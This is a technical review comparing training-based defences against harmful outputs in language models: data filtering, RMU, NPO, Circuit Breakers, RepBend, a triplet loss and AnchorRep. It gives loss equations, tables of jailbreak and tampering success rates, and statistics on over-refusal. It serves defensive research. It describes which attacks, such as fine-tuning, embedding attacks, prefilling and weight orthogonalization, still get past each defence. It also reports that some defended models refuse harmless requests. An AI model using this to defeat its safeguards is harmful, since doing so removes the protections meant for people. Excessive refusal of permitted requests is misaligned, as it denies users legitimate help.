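Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data is meant to keep a model from learning the harmful ability at all, so that there is nothing to block later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens filtered this way. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total, while a gentler one had a small classifier recheck some of them first. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

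Filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well before any tampering, but filtering held up better under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models. To limit how much models could gain by picking the longest answer, the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also scored each option separately.

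Rathi and Radford (2026) compared training-data filtering with RMU in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some filters removed whole documents, and others hid only medical words and phrases. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

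| Defence, 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Removing medical documents | 1.5 times as many tokens |
| Letting the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them | 3 times |
| Hiding medical tokens completely | 13 times |

Models trained with RMU began with by far the worst predictions of medical text, but these improved almost as soon as fine-tuning started. RMU's disadvantage also grew with model size, so it may be greater still in larger models, though 1.8 billion parameters is far too small to be sure.

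Document filtering looks much less effective here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Medicine is a far broader subject than hazardous biology, so filtering probably misses more of it in documents about other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they compared filtering with circuit breaking instead of RMU.

Developers who use filtering have to decide what to remove before training begins, and they cannot apply the method to a finished model. Filtering is also poorly suited to many of the requests in jailbreak benchmarks, such as writing a fraudulent email, which takes no specialised knowledge that a filter could remove.

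A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered hazardous biology questions well. Models with circuit breaking did not, so the researchers combined the two defences. The combination resisted several attacks better than either defence alone, but none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

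## RepBend and the 2025 comparison of all three methods

Representation Rerouting (RR), the Circuit Breakers loss, turns harmful activations away from their original direction but doesn't specify a new one. RepBend, short for representation bending, adds a term that is meant to pull them towards the activations behind refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They also trained RMU, NPO and Circuit Breakers on the same data and reported results for all three under the same set of attacks.

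RepBend builds on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. That vector is usually the difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts. RepBend instead uses similar differences in a training loss, which changes the model's weights.

### The four terms of the loss

RepBend minimises

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β S + γ KL(M‖M′)

Here M is the reference model and M′ is the model in training. The vector v_s is the difference between their activations on safe text, and v_u is the same difference on unsafe text. Safe text includes ordinary conversations and harmful requests followed by refusals, while unsafe text pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. S is the average cosine similarity between the activations of M′ on different examples that contain harmful requests. Yousefpour and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.1 and γ to 0.3.

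The term ½‖v_s‖ keeps activations on safe text close to the original, as RR's retain term does.

The term −α‖v_u‖ replaces RR's cosine loss with a reward for distance. In the earlier example, a token from a hazardous text had the activation (3, 4). The table compares the two forget terms after various changes to that activation.

| New activation | Distance from (3, 4) | RR forget loss | RepBend forget term |
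|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| (4, −3) | 7.1 | 0 | −3.5 |
| (−3, −4) | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| (40, −30) | 50.2 | 0 | −25.1 |

Unlike RR's loss, RepBend's term has no lower bound, and its slope stays the same however far the activation has moved. Gradient ascent, whose loss also has no lower bound, ruined models that trained for too long. In RepBend, only the other terms and the fixed number of training steps limit how far the activation moves.

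As the row for (6, 8) shows, RepBend's term also rewards making an activation longer without changing its direction. Because models rescale each vector before a layer processes it, later layers might still receive much the same information. A large distance therefore doesn't guarantee that the harmful answer breaks down.

The similarity term, −βS, depends on direction. Suppose training moves the activations for two harmful answers to (40, −30) and (−40, 30). Both are 50.2 away from (3, 4), so the distance term is equally low for each. But their cosine similarity is −1, so the similarity term is +0.1. It would be −0.1 if both activations pointed the same way.

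The examples used for S include harmful requests followed by refusals, and the retain term keeps the activations of these refusals near their original values. The easiest way to increase the similarity should therefore be to move the activations of harmful answers towards those of refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues describe the aim as a single refusal-like direction. RMU also has a shared target, but it is random, so the model has not learned to associate it with any particular reply.

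The last term, γ KL(M‖M′), compares the two models' next-token predictions on safe text. RR has no such term.

Yousefpour and colleagues tested these choices by changing one weight at a time. Without the similarity term (weighted by β), Llama 3 gave many more harmful answers. A small β fixed this, and larger values made little further difference. Without the KL term (weighted by γ), the model refused more harmless XSTest questions, but a large γ raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench. An α between 0.25 and 0.5 gave the best balance.

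Like RR, RepBend trains LoRA adapters, but it applies its forget term from layer 20 to the last layer, whereas RR uses layers 10 and 20. The researchers found that using later layers gave the lowest ASR but required more tuning to preserve the model's general abilities.

They also examined the trained Llama 3 model with the logit lens. Given a harmful request, the model refused with high confidence. When they forced a compliant opening, its predictions became uncertain and it wrote random tokens. The similarity term therefore does not always produce a refusal.

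### How the comparison worked

The training data contained 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: WildGuardMix (harmful and harmless requests), UltraChat (ordinary conversations) and WildJailbreak (harmful requests). An open model without safety training wrote harmful answers to the WildJailbreak requests, and the researchers paired these with refusals. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method, and also tested the Circuit Breakers models that Gray Swan had released. Below, "retrained" refers to the researchers' own Circuit Breakers models and "released" refers to Gray Swan's.

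The methods used the same data but different amounts of training. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives 600 examples for RMU and 3,200 for the retrained Circuit Breakers. NPO used 9,600 on Mistral and 2,400 on Llama 3, while RepBend used 4,800 on Mistral and 7,200 on Llama 3.

The five black-box tests were HarmBench, WildGuardTest, DAN, TrustLLM-Jailbreak and PAP, all of which use prompts prepared in advance. None includes PAIR or a multi-turn attack, both of which had worked better than most other attacks against Circuit Breakers. The three white-box tests were GCG, prefilling and an embedding attack.

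Only WildGuardTest resembles the training data. The table separates it from the other seven tests, whose average follows from the published scores.

| Method | Mistral, WildGuardTest | Mistral, other seven | Mistral, all eight | Llama 3, WildGuardTest | Llama 3, other seven | Llama 3, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.0% | 61.7% | 60.6% | 15.5% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| NPO | 2.8% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
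| RMU | 7.5% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Circuit Breakers, retrained | 16.3% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| Circuit Breakers, released | 8.5% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| RepBend | 9.0% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

RepBend had the lowest average on both models, with reductions of 95% on Mistral and 91% on Llama 3. But NPO and the released Circuit Breakers both did better on WildGuardTest. RepBend's advantage comes from the tests that differ from its training data, where a defence against unforeseen attacks needs to work.

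Much of that advantage is in the white-box tests. RepBend's overall averages imply that its average white-box attack success rate is below 6% on both models, compared with 84.2% for undefended Mistral and 67.2% for undefended Llama 3. They also imply that the embedding attack succeeded against RepBend at most about 17% of the time, compared with 89.6% and 79.6% for the undefended models.

On GuidedBench, another black-box benchmark, RepBend and the released Circuit Breakers performed almost equally well. As scored by the HarmBench classifier, RepBend had an ASR of 3.5% on Mistral and 3.0% on Llama 3, while Circuit Breakers had 4.5% on Mistral and 2.5% on Llama 3.

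### Does NPO fail because it targets only outputs?

NPO did very well on the black-box tests and less well on the white-box tests. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which targets only outputs. If they are right, NPO should do worse under white-box attack than RMU and Circuit Breakers, which target activations.

| Method | Mistral, black-box | Mistral, white-box | Llama 3, black-box | Llama 3, white-box |
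|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.5% | 84.2% | 14.1% | 67.2% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 26.5% |
| RMU | 11.9% | 23.3% | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| Circuit Breakers, retrained | 13.8% | 28.1% | 2.9% | 18.0% |

The prediction holds on Llama 3, where NPO's white-box ASR was the highest of the three. On Mistral it was the lowest, about half that of the retrained Circuit Breakers, so targeting only outputs does not always leave a model weaker under white-box attack.

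A more modest version of the explanation fits both models. NPO loses more of its protection than the other two methods when the attacker gains access to the model's internals, even where it remains the strongest of the three. It reduced the black-box ASR by about 97% on Mistral and 92% on Llama 3, but the white-box ASR by only 84% and 61%. The reduction from the retrained Circuit Breakers fell much less, from 70% to 67% on Mistral and from 79% to 73% on Llama 3. RMU's reduction barely changed on Mistral and was larger for white-box attacks on Llama 3.

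The amount of training may also explain the difference between the models. NPO ran for 600 steps on Mistral but only 150 on Llama 3, so it may have done poorly on Llama 3 only because it had not lowered the probability of harmful answers far enough. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reduced the ASR of prefilling to 0% with a loss of the same kind. Running NPO for 600 steps on Llama 3 would help distinguish between the two explanations, but it might make the model refuse even more harmless requests.

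Another attack on Llama 3, weight orthogonalization, supports the original explanation more strongly. This attack edits the weights so that the model can no longer refuse in its usual way. The table shows how often each model then answered harmful requests.

| Llama 3 model | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| NPO | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Circuit Breakers, released | 33.8% | 31.0% |
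| RepBend | 5.9% | 7.5% |

NPO gave so little protection that the edited model wrote the harmful answers nearly as often as the undefended model. If NPO had made the whole of each harmful answer improbable, the edited model should have produced nonsense or something harmless. The result therefore suggests that NPO had mainly strengthened refusals, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that NPO mostly changes the first few tokens. But the test used the lightly trained Llama 3 version and left out Mistral and RMU, so it does not rule out an effect of training time.

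Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later repeated part of the comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, training NPO and Circuit Breakers on samples from the same three datasets. Their white-box attacks were GCG, AutoDAN and one that removes a chat's formatting tokens.

| Model | White-box ASR, undefended | NPO | Circuit Breakers |
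|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.1% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.2% | 1.1% | 10.9% |

NPO did better than Circuit Breakers on all three models, including Llama 3. White-box access is evidently not enough to defeat it. However, these attacks all change the text the model receives. None of them supplied the start of the answer, optimised the input vectors or edited the weights. Where NPO is weak, it is probably weak against attacks that bypass the prompt rather than white-box attacks in general.

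### What the defences cost

The model trained with NPO had a low black-box ASR but also refused many harmless requests. In the next table, the XSTest and WildJailbreak-Benign columns show the share of requests the model complied with. General ability is the average score on eight tests, including MMLU, mathematics, coding and MT-Bench, with the MT-Bench score multiplied by ten.

| Method | Mistral, XSTest | Mistral, WildJailbreak-Benign | Mistral, general ability | Llama 3, XSTest | Llama 3, WildJailbreak-Benign | Llama 3, general ability |
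|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.8% | 100.0% | 59.2 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| NPO | 68.9% | 70.0% | 53.9 | 74.5% | 43.2% | 66.7 |
| RMU | 78.4% | 90.4% | 47.3 | 76.9% | 72.4% | 54.8 |
| Circuit Breakers, retrained | 86.9% | 97.6% | 59.0 | 84.4% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
| Circuit Breakers, released | 86.2% | 82.0% | 58.9 | 85.8% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
| RepBend | 84.9% | 93.6% | 57.7 | 84.1% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

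On Llama 3, NPO left general ability almost unchanged, but the model complied with fewer than half of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Part of its low ASR on disguised harmful requests may therefore come from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. NPO also damaged reasoning on Mistral, where the score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.9 to 22.5, although MT-Bench fell only from 7.72 to 7.31.

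The retain set did not solve this. Adding it to NPO on Mistral raised compliance with WildJailbreak-Benign from 50.0% to 70.0% and the MT-Bench score from 4.67 to 7.31. On Llama 3, it lowered compliance from 76.0% to 43.2% and the ASR on undisguised HarmBench requests from 11.3% to 2.2%. A retain set that contains refusals as well as ordinary conversations can evidently make a model more cautious.

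RMU damaged written answers most. On Llama 3, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.84 to 4.01, but its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 74.5 to 73.5. The retrained Circuit Breakers did better than RMU on all three measures on that model, with a lower ASR, more compliance with harmless requests and less loss of general ability. RMU's results may reflect poor settings as much as the method itself. It had the least training, and earlier work had found it sensitive to the length of its target vector and the choice of layer.

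Of the three older methods, RR had the least effect on the models' normal behaviour. The retrained versions stayed within 0.6 points of the undefended models' general ability and within 3 percentage points of their compliance on both tests. They also blocked fewer attacks, and on Mistral the retrained RR model had the highest average ASR of the defences in the table.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with harder tests of over-refusal, in which they averaged refusal rates over three collections of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

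| Model | Refusal rate, undefended | NPO | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.5% | 68.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.3% | 89.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 55.1% | 15.6% |

Models trained with NPO again refused far more harmless requests than those trained with Circuit Breakers. On the hardest collection, a subset of OR-Bench, the NPO version of Llama 3 refused 98.7% of them. On Qwen2.5, Circuit Breakers lowered the average ASR only from 18.1% to 16.9%, though it also appeared to do no harm. Its settings seem not to have suited that model.

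To find out why defences refuse these requests, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes to distinguish a model's activations on 100 harmful prompts from those on 100 ordinary ones. The probes did this accurately but tended to classify harmless OR-Bench requests as harmful. If the activations for harmful and OR-Bench requests overlap, a loss that disrupts the harmful ones will tend to disrupt the harmless ones too. However, the harmless prompts used to train the probes were all ordinary, so the activations could still differ in ways the probes did not detect. Probes trained on alarming but harmless requests might detect such a difference.

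### How the failures look

The RepBend paper includes example responses that show how differently the methods fail. When asked which way of making a toxic gas would be easiest at home, the NPO model gave the same opening as the undefended Llama 3, the released Circuit Breakers model wrote a few disconnected words, and the RepBend model repeated a meaningless string. When asked for instructions for making a nerve agent, the NPO model clearly refused, while the other two again produced incoherent text.

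NPO's failures are therefore easy to miss from the wording alone. A model trained with NPO usually blocks requests in fluent English, whether or not they are harmful, and when it fails to block one, its answer can be as coherent as before training. Models trained with RR or RepBend more often produce visibly damaged text.

The NPO and Circuit Breakers models both complied with a request to rewrite an encyclopaedia article so that it blamed the protesters for a massacre, while the RepBend model produced gibberish. Writing such a text requires no specialist knowledge, and the task differs only slightly from a legitimate edit. RepBend's developers chose these examples to illustrate its advantages, so the examples give little indication of how often each failure occurs.

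Yousefpour and colleagues found garbled responses to only 3 of 320 HarmBench requests on Llama 3. They saw more on Mistral and under white-box attack, but gave no rate for either. The increase on Mistral is possibly because a model with weaker safety training needs a larger change to its activations.

ASR alone cannot reveal this problem, because a garbled answer counts as a blocked attack. *AnchorRep* (2026) therefore measures the Benign Garble Rate on 1,320 harmless OR-Bench prompts, and reports that defences applied to early layers can reach an ASR of 0% while producing garbled text. RepBend's compliance scores give a rough upper limit on how often it garbles responses to harmless prompts. If GPT-4 counted every garbled response as non-compliant, at most 6.4% of responses to WildJailbreak-Benign were garbled on Mistral and 10.8% on Llama 3.

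### How much weight the ranking can bear

RepBend's developers ran the comparison, and they tuned their own method carefully. They searched over three batch sizes, three learning rates, four training lengths and five values for each of the three loss weights, or 4,500 possible combinations before counting the choice of layers. They used sixteen GPUs for 60 hours. For RMU and the retrained Circuit Breakers, they list one setting each. They also studied RepBend's settings on WildGuardTest, HarmBench and PAP, which are part of the final comparison. If they chose the settings from those results, RepBend's scores on those tests are somewhat optimistic.

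The researchers acknowledge that RepBend can be sensitive to its loss weights, but a smaller experiment suggests that it does not need a full search for every model. They kept the layers and loss weights fixed and adjusted only the learning rate and number of steps. RepBend lowered the WildGuardTest ASR from 28.7% to 1.3% on Gemma 2 2B and from 33.1% to 6.7% on Qwen2.5 14B. Compliance with WildJailbreak-Benign fell from 98.8% to 82.8% on Gemma but stayed almost the same on Qwen. They did not run the other methods on these models.

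The two versions of Circuit Breakers show how much the method's results depend on training data and settings. On Mistral, the released version had an average ASR of 11.7% and the retrained version 19.2%. This 7.5-point gap is nearly as large as the 8.5-point gap between the released version and RepBend. On Llama 3, the two versions had similar ASRs, but the released version complied with 52.4% of WildJailbreak-Benign requests and the retrained version with 89.2%. Their XSTest scores differed by less than two points, perhaps because Gray Swan had trained the released models on XSTest.

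The released models also did worse on undisguised HarmBench requests than in their developers' own tests. Yousefpour and colleagues report an ASR of 13.4% for each model, while Zou and colleagues measured 4.9% for Mistral and 1.2% for Llama 3. The requests may have differed, since the newer set includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which the released Llama 3 model supplied. Zou and colleagues also corrected the classifier's labels by hand. The two newer scores match to the second decimal place, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

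Simpler defences did well on the easier black-box tests. With a written safety instruction, Llama 3 had an ASR of 0.3% on HarmBench and 2.3% on WildGuardTest, compared with 3.8% and 7.9% for the retrained Circuit Breakers, but its compliance on WildJailbreak-Benign fell to 65.6%. On Mistral, ordinary refusal training beat the retrained Circuit Breakers on both tests but lowered MT-Bench from 7.72 to 5.98. The argument for changing activations therefore depends mostly on results against white-box attacks and on how much useful behaviour the model keeps.

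The choice of white-box attacks matters for RepBend too. Yousefpour and colleagues also tested a second embedding attack, SCAV-Embedding.

| Model | HarmBench, undefended | HarmBench, RepBend | WildGuardTest, undefended | WildGuardTest, RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 23.8% | 62.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 39.1% | 60.5% | 32.2% |

On Llama 3, RepBend reduced the attack's success on HarmBench by only a third. Adding this result to the eight main tests would raise RepBend's average ASR on that model from 3.1% to 7.1%. The researchers did not test the other defences this way, so the averages for those defences might rise too. When the attacker had to convert the vectors back into a text prompt, the ASR fell to 0% on both RepBend models, compared with 84% and 76% on the undefended ones. As with the older methods, fine-tuning a RepBend model on unsafe data can restore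 the harmful behaviour.

### Recalculating the overall scores

To rank the methods, Yousefpour and colleagues combined the three measures into one score:

overall = [ (100 − average ASR) + average compliance + general ability ] / 3

For NPO on Mistral, the formula gives (94.17 + 69.45 + 53.94) / 3 = 72.5, but the preprint's table lists 74.5. Two other Mistral scores do not match the formula either.

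| Mistral 7B | Overall score in the preprint | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Circuit Breakers, retrained | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Circuit Breakers, released | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| NPO | 74.5 | 72.5 |
| RMU | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| R2D2 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| Undefended | 63.8 | 63.8 |

Swapping the general ability scores of R2D2 and the released Circuit Breakers, 48.4 and 58.9, explains their errors, since it reproduces both printed results exactly. Their coding scores also seem to be swapped in the detailed results, because their general ability averages are correct only if those scores are switched. NPO's score may be a typing error, with a 4 in place of a 2.

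RepBend still ranks first after the corrections, but the order below it changes. The released version of Circuit Breakers, which had ranked behind NPO, now scores almost the same as the retrained version, so both versions beat NPO and RMU on Mistral.

The Llama 3 scores match the formula to within rounding. RepBend scored 83.1, the retrained Circuit Breakers 81.6, and the released version 75.9. NPO scored 71.6 and RMU 72.9, both below the undefended model's 73.9. By this measure, NPO's refusals and RMU's damage to Llama 3's abilities outweighed the gains in safety.

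That verdict depends on giving the three measures equal weight, which would make little sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon. RepBend's lead over the retrained Circuit Breakers depends less on the weights. If compliance and general ability are weighted equally, RepBend stays ahead unless safety counts for less than about 12% of the score on Mistral or 7% on Llama 3.

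## Newer training losses and the failures they were built to fix (June 2025 to November 2026)

RepBend's forget term pushes harmful activations away without limit, and a triplet loss published in June 2025 added a point where the push stops. AnchorRep (September 2026) targets jailbreaks that an attacker develops on one model and uses on another, while honeypot training (November 2026) tries to make the answers from a successful attack useless. Their developers tested both methods only on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

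### A triplet loss with a stopping point

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) listed four properties that a defended model's activations should have and checked which of them each loss rewards.

| Property | Circuit Breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activations stay near their originals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
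| Harmful activations move away from their originals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations move close to one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless and harmful activations move apart | No | No | Yes |

The triplet loss comes from face recognition. It compares an item a with a positive example p, which should be close to it, and a negative example n, which should be further away:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

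Here d is a distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least m. In face recognition, a might be a photograph of one person, p another photograph of the same person, and n a photograph of someone else.

The defence uses one triplet for harmful text and one for harmless text:

L_forget = mean_F max(0, d(h, h̄) − d(h, h₀) + m_F)

L_retain = mean_R max(0, d(h, h₀) − d(h, h̄) + m_R)

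As before, h is the new activation and h₀ is the reference model's. h̄ is the mean of the new activations on the harmful examples in the current batch. The forget term pulls harmful activations towards h̄ and away from their originals, and the retain term does the reverse for harmless ones. Simko and colleagues used a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, and added a KL term on harmless text.

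Suppose d is Euclidean distance and m_F is 8. A harmful token has the original activation (3, 4) and the new activation (3, −6), and the mean h̄ is (6, −10). The new activation is 5 away from the mean and 10 away from the original, so the loss is 5 − 10 + 8 = 3. If training moves it to (3, −10) while the mean stays where it is, the distances become 3 and 14. The sum is then 3 − 14 + 8 = −3, so the loss is zero and training stops pushing this activation.

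The Circuit Breakers loss is what remains after removing some of these distances. Set the distance to h̄ to zero, use cosine distance, 1 − cos(h, h₀), for the other one, and set the margin to 1. The forget term becomes

max(0, 0 − (1 − cos(h, h₀)) + 1) = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

which is the RR forget term. On harmless text, removing the distance to h̄ and the margin leaves only the distance between the new and original activations, as in RR's retain term.

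RepBend corresponds to the triplet loss with a margin so large that the loss never reaches zero. Its similarity term also fits, because activations that resemble one another are close to their mean. For n activations of length 1 whose mean has length r, the average cosine similarity between pairs is (nr² − 1)/(n − 1), and the average cosine distance from the mean is 1 − r. Increasing r raises the similarity and lowers the distance, so both terms reward the same clustering, though not with the same strength. The match leaves out RepBend's KL term and the refusals that RepBend includes in its similarity term. The triplet loss clusters only the activations of harmful answers, so the point where they gather need not resemble a refusal.

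Simko and colleagues also collected harmful activations differently from Zou and colleagues, who had removed the request from some training examples so that the activations would not reflect a refusal. The triplet method can instead use an attack module, a small trainable component that alters the activations at a random layer until the model gives harmful answers. With this option, 30% of the harmful activations used in training came from the attacked model. Training took up to 12 hours on one GPU, compared with 20 minutes for Circuit Breakers.

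### What the triplet loss improved

The paper compares its models with the released Circuit Breakers and RepBend models. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger version of GCG that adapts to the model's actual answers. The embedding attack was run in six configurations on each request, and the most harmful result was kept.

| Llama 3 8B | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
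|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.5% | 31.3% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13.8% | 2.9% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 2.9% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 3.8% | 0% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The paper's headline results are reductions in attack success rate (ASR) from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. Both reductions are relative to Circuit Breakers, not the undefended model. The two results come from different versions of the method and different judges. The 5% is the StrongREJECT score for the version with the attack module, and the 0% is the HarmBench classifier's score for the version without it. When the HarmBench classifier was used on the version with the module, the ASR for embedding attacks was 75.6%. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to answers that start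 by complying and then turn into nonsense, which the HarmBench classifier tends to count as harmful.

The samples were small, with 80 requests for the GCG attacks and 41 for the embedding attack. Even with no successes in 80 attempts, the true attack success rate could be almost 4%.

In the embedding results, the ranking of Circuit Breakers and RepBend also depended on the attack configuration. By StrongREJECT's scores, one configuration succeeded on 12% of requests against Circuit Breakers and 2% against RepBend, while another succeeded on 2% and 20%, respectively. No configuration succeeded on more than about 2% of requests against the triplet model with the attack module.

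The researchers trained simpler versions of the loss to find out which parts mattered. One resembled RepBend but had a margin and mixed distances, and its embedding ASR was 7.3%, compared with 39.0% for RepBend. Adding the distance between harmless and harmful activations gave an ASR of 12.2%, a difference of only two requests. The margin and the way of measuring distance therefore seem to matter more than separating harmless from harmful activations, the one property that neither older loss had.

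The method worked less well on Mistral 7B. With StrongREJECT scoring, the attack success rate for embedding attacks was 34.1% for the method and 41.5% for Circuit Breakers. With the HarmBench classifier, the method did worse than Circuit Breakers, at 97.6% against 85.4%. Simko and colleagues had reused the settings from Llama 3, so better tuning might help.

General ability hardly changed on either model. But the released RepBend version of Llama 3 scored 49.1% on school mathematics problems, down from 75.4%. In some answers, it began a correct calculation and then produced meaningless fragments. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported only a small loss of general ability for RepBend.

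None of these ability tests used harmless requests that sound dangerous. *AnchorRep* later included a retrained triplet model in its comparison, and that model had serious problems with such requests.

### AnchorRep and attacks that transfer between models

*AnchorRep* proposes that jailbreaks transfer between models because the models arrange harmful requests similarly in activation space. The method trains the defended model to arrange them differently from a second, frozen model, called the anchor.

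Two models' activations are not directly comparable, because each model uses its dimensions differently and may have a different number of them. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model relates the prompts to one another. For each model, the researchers take the activations for the same prompts, subtract their mean, and make a table K of the dot products between every pair. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

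CKA = Σ K₁K₂ / √(Σ K₁² × Σ K₂²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The next table compares four imaginary models on three requests. The activations in each row already have a mean of zero.

| Model | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | CKA with model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, −3) | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.75 |
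| D | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Model B has the same arrangement as A, only rotated and stretched, so CKA stays at 1. In model D, requests 1 and 3 are at the same point, whereas in A they are at opposite ends, and CKA falls to 0. The comparison needs at least three requests, because with two, subtracting the mean always leaves two opposite vectors, so CKA is 1 for any pair of models.

Among pairs of related models, those with a higher CKA also had a higher transfer ASR, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation may reflect differences in safety training, which weakens the evidence that similarity causes transfer. Of the 26 pairs, 15 were from the Mistral family, whose models are nearly identical by CKA and mostly easy to jailbreak, and 10 were from the Llama family, whose models are less similar and mostly harder to jailbreak. Between unrelated families, the correlation was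 −0.34.

AnchorRep's loss has five terms:

L = γ CKA − α mean_F cos(h, r) + β mean w‖h − h₀‖² + ε KL + δ L_SFT

The CKA term reduces the similarity between the defended model and the anchor. The next term moves the activations of harmful prompts towards r, the refusal direction. The β term keeps activations near their originals, with w five times as large for harmless prompts as for harmful ones. The KL term preserves the model's predictions on harmless prompts. L_SFT is ordinary refusal training, which the Llama 3 version leaves out. All the activations come from the last token of the prompt at the middle layer, whereas RR also uses those of the harmful answer.

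Training used only 30 harmful prompts, along with 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 harmless XSTest questions. It took 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

### How well AnchorRep stopped transferred attacks

The researchers optimised 100 GCG prompts on each of 20 open models and tried all 2,000 on five models defended with AnchorRep. The transfer attack success rate (ASR) was at most 1.1% on every defended model. However, only Mistral 7B had been very vulnerable before the defence. Its overall ASR, as checked by hand, fell from 36.0% to 1.1%, while the other four models had started at 2.9% or less. On HarmBench requests, AnchorRep reduced Mistral's ASR from 11.8% to 2.0%, but Qwen1.5 14B's rose from 5.4% to 6.4%.

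It is also doubtful that the CKA term stops the attacks. The next table shows the results on Mistral when the researchers changed only the term's weight, γ, in the loss. Changes in refusals are in percentage points, measured on harmless requests from the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| CKA weight γ | Transfer ASR | Change in refusals | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | +32.4 | −0.29 |
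| 0.18 | 0.0% | +76.4 | −1.42 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 | −2.34 |

Without the CKA term, no transferred attack succeeded, so the other terms, two of which train the model to refuse, were evidently enough to block these attacks. *AnchorRep* describes CKA as a way to limit those terms so that the model does not refuse too much. But refusals did not fall steadily as γ rose, and the researchers chose the final design after about 300 training runs, so the good result at γ = 0.7 may partly result from that search.

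The batch size is another reason for doubt. *AnchorRep* reports using 2 to 4 prompts in each CKA calculation in one passage and 8 to 16 in another. When a step uses only two prompts, CKA is exactly 1, so the CKA term cannot change the weights.

AnchorRep gave much less protection when the researchers attacked the defended models directly. Each cell shows the ASR before and after the defence, on 100 requests.

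| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 → 2% | 76 → 40% | 86 → 54% | 42 → 10% | 54 → 42% |
| Embedding attack | 68 → 40% | 82 → 40% | 94 → 88% | 90 → 86% | 60 → 52% |
| PAIR | 50 → 0% | 76 → 66% | 54 → 40% | 20 → 18% | 48 → 38% |
| AutoDAN | 4 → 0% | 76 → 2% | 48 → 10% | 0 → 0% | 76 → 64% |
| TAP | 50 → 42% | 58 → 58% | 70 → 56% | 14 → 12% | 48 → 48% |

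The embedding attack still worked on at least 40% of requests on every model. TAP, which rewords the request, was almost unaffected on most models. The AnchorRep paper suggests that changing a request's meaning can avoid the part of activation space that the defence alters. But this explanation is incomplete, because PAIR also rewords requests and its attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 50% to zero.

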